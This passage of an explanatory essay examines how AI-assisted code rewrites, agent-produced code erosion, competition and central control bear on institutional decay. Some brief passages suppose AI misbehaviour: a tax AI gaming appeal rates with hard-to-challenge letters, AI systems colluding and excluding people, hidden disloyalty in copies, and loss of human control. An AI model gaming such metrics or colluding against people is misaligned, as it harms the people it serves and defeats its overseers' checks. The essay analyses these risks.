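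There is some outside evidence that the Rust version works. Prisma, a database company, had run into memory leaks and failed connections with the old version. It tested the Rust version on the same problems, found that it handled them, and launched a product on it.

Sumner says that until very recently a project like Bun could choose its language only once. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concludes from Bun that projects are becoming less locked in to their programming languages. But Sumner kept Bun's architecture, which by Hanson's standard is the hardest part to change, so that his team would still recognise the code.

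The agents did untangle some of the structure. Sumner wanted to divide the program into about 100 parts that could compile separately, but many of the parts depended on each other in circles. Removing these circular dependencies exposed about 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed. The compiler could list all of these errors, which it cannot do for dependencies outside the program.

### Why a faster rewrite is also a safer one

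Rewrites used to overrun because the old system kept changing. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a typical project that engineers expect to finish in nine months. After nine months, new features in the old system have created another six months of work, and still more features arrive during those six. If each month of rewriting leaves two-thirds of a month of new work, the total is

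9/(1 − 2/3) = 27 months.

Suppose AI makes rewriting 30 times faster, so that nine months of work takes nine days. If the old system keeps gaining features at the old rate, the team finishes the rewrite in just over nine days. If AI also speeds up work on the old system 30 times, the rewrite takes 27 days. Either way, the team no longer has to choose between a rewrite and a year of improvements for users.

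Other projects have had similar results. Willison quotes a developer of the Ladybird web browser who used agents to translate C++ code into about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks instead of several months. The developer required byte-for-byte identical output from the old and new versions, and found no regressions. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* (2026) describes replacing the scripting engine of a software monitoring tool. The work changed about 77,000 lines in five weeks, and the maintainer credits close guidance from someone who knew the project's architecture and users.

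*We Pointed AI at Ten Years of Code* (Elmorabea, 2026) describes a worse experience at the software company Luciq. In late 2025, engineers there asked AI agents to study a decade-old product before changing it, and answered the agents' questions about its design. Elmorabea, one of the engineers, concluded that the AI could not understand the code. Models have improved since then, but most of these accounts come from people who led successful projects, and engineers whose rewrites fail have less reason to write about them.

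Bun and Ladybird also had a good way to compare the new version with the old. The IRS could check its new master file in the same way, but it also has to find everything that depends on the file. AI might read the code of all the connected applications far faster than people could, which would help with finding these dependencies as well as with translation. But it would not find dependencies that exist only in an employee's routine or a private spreadsheet.

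### What a translation of PostgreSQL left behind

PostgreSQL is a free database system that has been in development for about 40 years. In 2026 Michael Malis, an engineer with long experience of it, tried to rebuild it in Rust under the name pgrust. According to the project's original description, malisper's *pgrust*, architectural decisions from the 1980s still cause trouble.

Malis first asked OpenAI's Codex agents to write a new version of PostgreSQL from scratch. In two weeks they produced 250,000 lines that passed about a third of PostgreSQL's own tests. Feng's *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* recounts that Malis announced a score of 96 percent in early May but set this version aside in June. For the second attempt, a conventional tool translated the original C code line by line, and Claude then rewrote it in pieces. After 13 days Malis had 2.4 million lines of Rust, which passed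 the core tests.

Feng argues that the second attempt worked because it kept decades of accumulated fixes that the first had thrown away. This is plausible, but Malis had also switched to a different model, so comparing the two attempts does not show how much the method mattered. Feng's own company is built on PostgreSQL, which may make him less sympathetic to replacing it.

Passing the tests reproduced only part of what PostgreSQL's users depend on:

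| What users depend on | What the Rust version offered in mid-2026 | Who else would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Passed 46,066 test queries | Nobody, where the tests are complete |
| Stored data | Could open existing data files | Nobody |
| Extensions | Could not run existing ones | The people who maintain them |
| Licence | Different from PostgreSQL's | Whoever holds the rights to the new code |
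| Long-term support | No record in production | An organisation willing to take responsibility |

Even the first row has gaps. The public tests ran one at a time, and the setting that makes sure data has reached the disk was switched off, so they revealed little about what happens when many people use the database at once or the power fails.

More than 500 PostgreSQL extensions are in practical use. They add features such as maps, and many call PostgreSQL's internal functions directly. A new version can keep those functions, which limits how far its design can change, or drop them and require new extensions. Feng expects that AI may soon be able to translate much of this code too. But the maintainers of each extension would have to adopt the translation, or someone else would have to maintain a competing version.

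Users also come to rely on behaviour that nobody promised them, which programmers call Hyrum's law. During Bun's translation, some tests failed because the new version read deeply nested data that the old one had rejected. This was an improvement, but a program that relied on the rejection would have stopped working.

Contracts and law can entrench a design even after the code becomes cheap to replace. A bank may choose a database because a supplier will be responsible for it over the next decade, and even a perfect translation of the code does not provide that assurance. PostgreSQL's developers cannot merge Malis's code under their own licence without permission. In *pgrust passes 100% of the Postgres regression tests*, Malis says his code is not ready for production and that he wants to make PostgreSQL easier to change from the inside. If he succeeds, his version may become less compatible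 with everything built around the original.

Bun avoided most of these problems because the same team owned the old program, the new one and the tests, and Bun's users could keep their own code. The IRS is in a harder position because, even if AI rewrote all its programs in a month, Congress would still have to amend the law that bans judging staff by enforcement results.

### Whether agents leave code harder to change

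AI could also create new entrenched designs faster than it removes old ones. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared each project before and after adoption, using 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor to account for wider trends.

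In the first month, adopters of Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain vanished after two months, but the code remained 42 percent more complex, as measured by a score for how hard its logic is to follow, and automatic checks gave 30 percent more warnings. Much of the increase in complexity came from having more code. After adjusting for size, Cursor was associated with a 9 percent increase in complexity.

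The researchers found that complexity slows later work, but they estimated that it would have had to rise about threefold to cancel Cursor's benefit. Some developers probably just stopped using the tool. The models Cursor used then are now very old, so the study is better evidence of how complexity affects a project than of what current agents produce.

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, up to GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7, which have since been superseded. They gave agents 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 stages. One problem began with a tool for searching Python files and later required the tool to search files in other languages. At each stage, the agent had to extend its own earlier code without knowing what would come next, and it could not see its previous conversation or the tests.

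They measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. A function is a named block of code, and its weight is

number of separate paths through it × √(number of lines).

Suppose a program has one large function, with 20 paths, 100 lines and a weight of 200, and ten small functions with a combined weight of 200. Only the large function exceeds the limit of ten paths, and it holds half the program's weight, so erosion is 50 percent. If an agent adds a feature by expanding the large function to 30 paths and 144 lines, that function's weight rises to 360 and erosion rises to 64 percent. If the agent instead writes two small functions with a combined weight of 50, erosion falls to 44 percent.

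Agents took the first course too often. Erosion rose in 77 percent of their runs, compared with 53 percent of 473 human-run projects. It averaged 68 percent in the agents' runs and 34 percent in the human-run projects. Erosion did not fall steadily with newer models. GPT 5.5 had less than earlier OpenAI models, but Opus 4.7 had slightly more than Opus 4.5. Telling agents to avoid sloppy code made their first versions much cleaner, but later changes still made the code worse in most cases.

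No agent passed every test for any problem, and the cost per stage more than doubled between the first stage and the last. This resembles the measurement Lemire asked for, but the later stages may have been harder. A fairer test would also let agents rebuild the program from scratch at each stage. If rebuilding cost less than extending the old code, erosion would matter less, because owners could discard a bad design before much else depended on it.

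### More code, but less review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company where, in June 2025, the chief technology officer ordered a doubling of output. Their data run from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time developers were using models up to Opus 4.6. Changes submitted per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. The researchers attributed an increase of about 50 percent to each developer's own use of AI, but could not tell how much of the rest AI had caused.

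The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise with AI adoption, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a design can become harder to change without anyone reversing an edit. Adopting AI was associated with 44 percent more changes in collections of code created since 2022, but only 12 percent more in older collections, an increase that could have been due to chance. The newer code also used more modern languages and tools, so age may not fully explain the difference, but the pattern fits the view that hidden dependencies limit what cheap labour can do.

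People also reviewed less of the code. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human review has also declined outside this company, and not only for code written by AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026, reviewers were writing 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on changes made with AI as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46 percent as many on changes with no trace of AI.

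Fewer comments do not prove that reviewers understand less, and an AI may be able to explain the code when someone needs to change it. He and colleagues also cite an experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. But if the AI's explanation is wrong, there may be nobody left who understands the code well enough to notice.

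Human work also limits how much of the new code reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers who used AI with similar developers from a year earlier. Across three generations of tools between 2022 and 2026, AI raised the number of saved code changes by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. Four app marketplaces gained new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

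The economists explain this with a model in which people cannot easily replace human effort, such as reviewing, with more code. Suppose code *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and count equally. With their estimate of how poorly one substitutes for the other, output is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 percent. This limit would rise if AI took over more of the human work, some of which automated reviewers already do. The study does not cover software that organisations build for their own use, which includes most of the oldest systems.

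### What could become entrenched in AI

AI systems also rest on early design choices. Most large language models use some form of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. In the standard version, the computation needed to relate words to one another grows with the square of the text's length. Developers have released models that mix transformer layers with kinds that need less computation, so they can change the design at least in part. They also train new models often, and a new model need not keep its predecessor's structure.

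The chips and their software may be harder to change. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2020 that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware, even if other ideas are better. Engineers have spent years making transformers run quickly on existing chips, so a rival design starts at a disadvantage. Much AI software also relies on CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in the 2000s for its own chips. Google trains its models on chips it designed, and Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so a large developer need not depend on one supplier. Smaller developers may lack the engineers to adapt their software to other chips, and they would gain the most if AI could do it cheaply.

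Some data formats affect more people than others. A model reads text as tokens from a fixed list and has weights for each token. Changing the list means retraining at least those weights, but users can go on typing ordinary text. Changing a protocol for agents affects more people because both sides of a connection have to follow it. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to use outside tools, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. Each new user makes it more valuable to others, as in Arthur's model. AI could write translators between protocols, but a translator cannot supply a safeguard that one of the protocols lacks.

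The clearest evidence of switching comes from coding tools. The company that He and colleagues studied was using Cursor in February 2025, added Claude Code by July, and had dropped Cursor by February 2026. Malis moved from Codex to Claude between his two attempts at PostgreSQL. Of the 806 projects in the earlier study of Cursor, 382 had files suggesting they might also use another AI tool.

Switching may become harder as companies fit models and tools to each other. Orlanski and colleagues point out that developers train leading models to work with their own harness, the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. A customer who changes models may have to change harnesses as well. A software company would still have little to convert, because coding tools all work on ordinary files. But a tax agency that had trained a model on its own past decisions could not transfer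 the altered weights to another company's model. It would have to repeat the training and then test the new model's judgement on its cases.

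## Whether competition would still replace failing systems

A tax agency stuck with an outdated AI system has no rival that could take over its work. A firm in the same position may lose its customers to a newcomer, which can choose a better design because it has built nothing on the old one. People who disagree about whether all large systems decay can agree that most firms, programs and organisms eventually end, while economies and biospheres keep renewing themselves. About a tenth of American businesses close each year and about as many open, yet the economy grows fairly steadily, as Thornton (2025) explains in *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*.

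This turnover can keep an economy efficient even if every firm decays. Suppose each firm loses 2 percent of its efficiency a year. If a tenth of firms close each year, whatever their age, and new ones take their place, average efficiency settles at about 85 percent of a new firm's. If only 2 percent close each year, it settles at about 51 percent. A single firm that never closed would fall to 13 percent of its original efficiency after a century.

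It is less clear how much real growth comes from replacement. *Innovative Growth Accounting* (Klenow and Li, 2020) estimated that firms up to five years old produced almost half of US growth between 1982 and 2013, three times their share of employment. Large established firms had a quarter of the workers but produced only a tenth of the growth. However, most growth came from existing firms improving their own products. *How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2016) also found that these improvements contributed more to growth than firms taking over each other's products.

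### Why good firms do not multiply

Evolution requires things that vary, survive at different rates and reproduce. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essay that Patel quotes, Gwern Branwen argues that firms vary and survive at different rates but do not reproduce, because they consist of people and cannot copy themselves.

The Price equation can be used to estimate how much it matters that successors copy their parents closely. In the example of the charities, selection raised average spending on fundraising from 20 to 22 percent in one generation because every successor copied its parent exactly. If successors kept only a tenth of what set their parents apart from the average, spending would rise to 20.2 percent. Firms can also imitate each other without reproducing, but large differences in efficiency persist, which suggests that imitation is difficult.

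Even if selection is too weak to breed much better firms, it can remove bad ones. Managers judge their plans by internal measures, such as the number of daily users, which give quick feedback but may be the wrong ones. Bankruptcy is slow and does not show which of a firm's many decisions caused the failure. But good internal figures cannot keep a firm alive forever if customers won't pay. Branwen therefore thinks a fast planning system needs a slower outside test to correct it.

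DeepMind used both kinds of feedback to train AI agents to play capture the flag in a video game. During matches, the agents learned from points for actions such as capturing a flag. Because an agent could collect points while its team lost, the researchers also compared results across a population of 30 agents. They replaced the less successful agents with copies of the better ones, changing, among other things, how much each action was worth to the agent.

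Profit is a weaker test when customers have nowhere else to go, and some organisations do not face it. The IRS could keep its telephone target for years without risking bankruptcy. Even in a competitive industry, a large firm such as Sears can take decades to fail.

### What changes when a firm can be copied

A firm made entirely of software would meet Branwen's third condition. Its owners could copy its best branch 100 times, change each copy slightly, and then copy those that earned the most. *What fully automated firms will look like* suggests that a firm might also do this with its departments, giving more money and computing power to those that performed well. Good methods could then spread much faster than they do among human firms.

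But copying reduces variety, because copies of one firm would share its weaknesses, just as copies of one model share mistakes when their answers are combined by vote. A single crisis could ruin them all and leave no different firm to replace them.

AI may also make industries that depend on private data harder for newcomers to enter, and those that depend mainly on code easier. Patel expects skilled labour to stop being an advantage, because any firm could run copies of equally good workers. Firms would instead depend on data and designs that others could not legally copy, such as the driving records that Tesla uses to train its cars. But if AI can rewrite a large program in days, a newcomer can match an old firm's software much sooner.

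### Whether one firm or state would absorb the rest

Replacement would stop if one firm or state took over all the others, and Dai thought cheap coordination could make this possible. Patel reaches a less definite conclusion from the economist Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist to avoid the costs of dealing through a market. On this theory, a firm should grow as long as organising another task itself costs less than buying the result from a supplier. AI would reduce the costs of organising work inside a firm, but it might also reduce the costs of finding suppliers and enforcing contracts. Firms would grow only if the savings inside the firm were larger.

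Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, applied the argument to empires in a talk in December 2025. Conquered land can supply troops for further conquests, yet no ancient empire took over the world. Millidge thinks this is because a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might want the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI ruler could give these jobs to copies of itself.

Countries with similar AI could all use easier coordination to reorganise their economies in the same way, so none would gain on the others. To dominate, a country would also need a large lead in what its AI could do. Suppose two economies start out equal, and AI lets one grow by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent. After five years, the first is about three times as large. If the second catches up with the technology after one year and then grows at the same rate, the first stays about 26 percent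 larger.

Large leads have happened before. According to Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent. A similar acceleration might give a country that started with 15 percent a dominant share, unless several countries accelerated at about the same time. Even if no country dominated, each might end up with one giant firm. These firms would still have foreign rivals, but their own governments might not let them fail.

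### Whether a world government would rot

Hanson worries about a world in which governments have no rivals. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he points out that policies are already converging without a formal world state. Officials in different countries belong to the same international community and are reluctant to depart from its consensus on matters such as medicine, finance and nuclear power. If every country adopts the same bad policy, people have no example of a better one.

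A world government could prevent wars and deal with global problems such as climate change, and Hanson does not argue that decay would outweigh these benefits. He asks whether such a government would renew itself like a biosphere or age like a single organism, but he leaves the question open. As a warning, he cites evidence that industries innovate less when very few firms dominate them. Those studies examine an "inverted U" pattern, in which innovation peaks at a moderate level of competition, so they do not imply that more competition is always better.

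A government can sometimes renew an old system without pressure from a rival. In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian ordered that Roman law be simplified, which Hanson compares to refactoring software. A world government could also let regions try different policies and then adopt the best. But it would decide what counted as success, and it would stay in power whatever the results. One commenter on Hanson's post recommended limiting a world government to global threats and human rights, and leaving nearly everything else to smaller units that could fail separately.

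### Olson's interest groups

The economist Mancur Olson thought stable countries could become rigid even if they had foreign rivals. In his 1982 book *The Rise and Decline of Nations*, he argued that stable countries accumulate interest groups that gain more from taking a larger share of national income than from helping it grow. *Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman 2007) reviews the theory and the attempts to test it.

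Suppose a group receives 1 percent of national income and can lobby for a new policy at a cost of £20 million. If a reform raised national income by £1 billion, the group would gain only £10 million, which is less than the cost of lobbying. But the group would profit from lobbying for a £100 million subsidy for itself, even if the subsidy reduced national income by £500 million, because it would bear only £5 million of that loss.

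Such groups form slowly, because people can benefit from the lobbying without helping to pay for it. The longer a country is stable, the more groups it has. They slow the adoption of new technology and make regulation more complex, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021). A revolution may remove the groups, but growth then requires stability to return, because constant upheaval creates new opportunities to seize wealth.

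The theory gives one reason to worry less about a single ruler. In the example, a group with half of national income would gain £500 million from the reform, so the group would have good reason to support it. A ruler with a stake in the whole world economy would have even more reason to support such a reform. But that ruler could still choose a bad policy by mistake, and would have no other country to learn from.

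Olson tested his theory on US states and found that older states had more union members and slower growth. He counted the age of the former Confederate states from the end of the Civil War, because their institutions had been rebuilt after it. However, *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?* (Oates and Wallis) used data covering the twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older states grew more slowly. Migration makes the question hard to settle, because people may leave older states for reasons unrelated to interest groups.

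Other tests have also produced conflicting results. *Interest Groups and Investment* (Coates and Heckelman, 2003) studied 42 countries and found that interest groups reduced investment in members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but had a different effect elsewhere. After reviewing more than 50 works, Heckelman judged the theory "generally but certainly not universally supported". *Special Interest Groups and Growth* (Hager, 2020) analysed the conflicting results statistically and suggested the theory was too complex for such tests to capture.

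A more recent paper, *The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth*, estimates that 10 percent more regulatory restrictions would reduce a typical state's annual growth by about a seventh, for example from 2.1 to 1.8 percent. It uses differences in states' ages to isolate the effect of regulation. This method relies on Olson's theory and could mislead if older states grow slowly for other reasons.

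AI workers with no interests of their own would not lobby to protect their jobs. But their owners might still lobby for subsidies or for rules that keep newcomers out, and AI could help them organise sooner.

### How competition can cause drift

The kind of selection that favoured fundraising among charities can also act on whole societies. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and sicker, but groups that kept hunting and gathering gradually lost their land.

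Digital minds could evolve much faster, because their owners could copy and modify them. Versions that cared only about work might displace the rest. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Szentes (2024) warns that selection could divert resources from what people value to the spread of AI, and uses an economic model to study whether markets could prevent this. Firms have a reason to produce what people want only while people have money to spend, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would continue to have it.

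Assadi identifies three things that might stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong agreements between states, or a defensive advantage so great that a group could safely ignore its rivals. If nothing else could stop it, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements) × P(no defensive advantage),

where the second and third probabilities assume that the earlier safeguards are absent. With values of 70, 60 and 50 percent, the result is 21 percent. Someone who gave all three the same value would have to put it below about 22 percent to bring the result under 1 percent. This calculation leaves out the chance that people die out or lose control to AI first. Nor does it say how bad an evolutionary future would be, which Assadi leaves open.

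Agreements can work without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved along one spot each day and enforced the rules themselves. Checking whether someone's AI complied with an agreement could be harder. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write nuclear inspection software that looked honest to expert readers but secretly gave false results. The winning program could wrongly identify an object with very little fissile material as a warhead.

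### Whether competition also produces cooperation

Millidge doubts that intense competition would destroy everything people value. Plankton compete intensely but remain diverse, partly because other species adapt to exploit any species that becomes common. He argues that human friendship, kindness and anger at cheats also came from competition, because people who cooperate can defeat those who don't.

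Traders have a reason to be honest only under certain conditions, such as roughly equal power, repeated dealings and a memory of who cheated. Suppose two traders gain 3 points each whenever both are honest. A trader who cheats gains 5 points once, but after that each gains only 1 point per deal because they no longer trust each other. Honesty earns more on average if the chance of another deal is always above 50 percent. A trader powerful enough to take 5 points every time has no such reason to be honest.

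AI systems might remember cheats longer than people do and be able to inspect each other's thoughts. But they might also differ much more in power, and some could merge instead of trading. One commenter on the talk argued that an AI with more chips could make more copies of itself and so would need partners less. Another thought AI systems might develop trust and even affection among themselves but exclude people.

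Millidge also thinks AI systems might join together into enormous minds, perhaps eventually a single one. These could suffer from what he calls "mind cancer", in which some parts start to reproduce for their own benefit. Agency costs would then reappear within the mind, even though it had formed partly to avoid them.

### How the remedies trade one problem for another

No remedy reduces all three problems without some risk of making one of them worse:

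| Remedy | Agency costs | Value drift | Design entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets | Keep loyal copies loyal, but restore any hidden disloyalty | Undo drift since the last save, along with learning | Make the saved version harder to replace as tests and rules build up around it |
| Central control | Can reduce conflict among AI workers, but leaves outsiders with less power over the centre | Can stop drift that competition causes, but not drift at the centre | Can change a design everywhere at once, but removes rival designs |
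| Open competition | Exposes waste if customers can judge the work | Removes firms that neglect their customers, but favours any goal that helps a firm survive | Replaces old designs along with the firms that use them, but can lock in shared standards |
| Modular design | Makes it easier to trace faults, but adds contracts and handovers | Can contain drift in one part, but lets parts drift separately | Makes parts easier to replace, but entrenches the connections between them |

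Resets are hard to combine with open competition. With the output figures from the earlier example, a firm that reset its copies every day would need 55 percent more copies to match a rival that reset them every 100 days. A government could require every firm to reset its AI equally often, but firms abroad could ignore the rule unless their own governments agreed to enforce it.

Modular design fits better with competition. A tax agency could buy AI systems from two developers, require both to use the same format for case files, and give each a random half of the cases. After a year, it could keep the system with fewer decisions overturned on appeal. Two systems would cost more than one, and the shared format would become harder to change. The agency would also have to check that the winner had made better decisions, because a system could reduce successful appeals by writing letters that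 taxpayers found hard to challenge.
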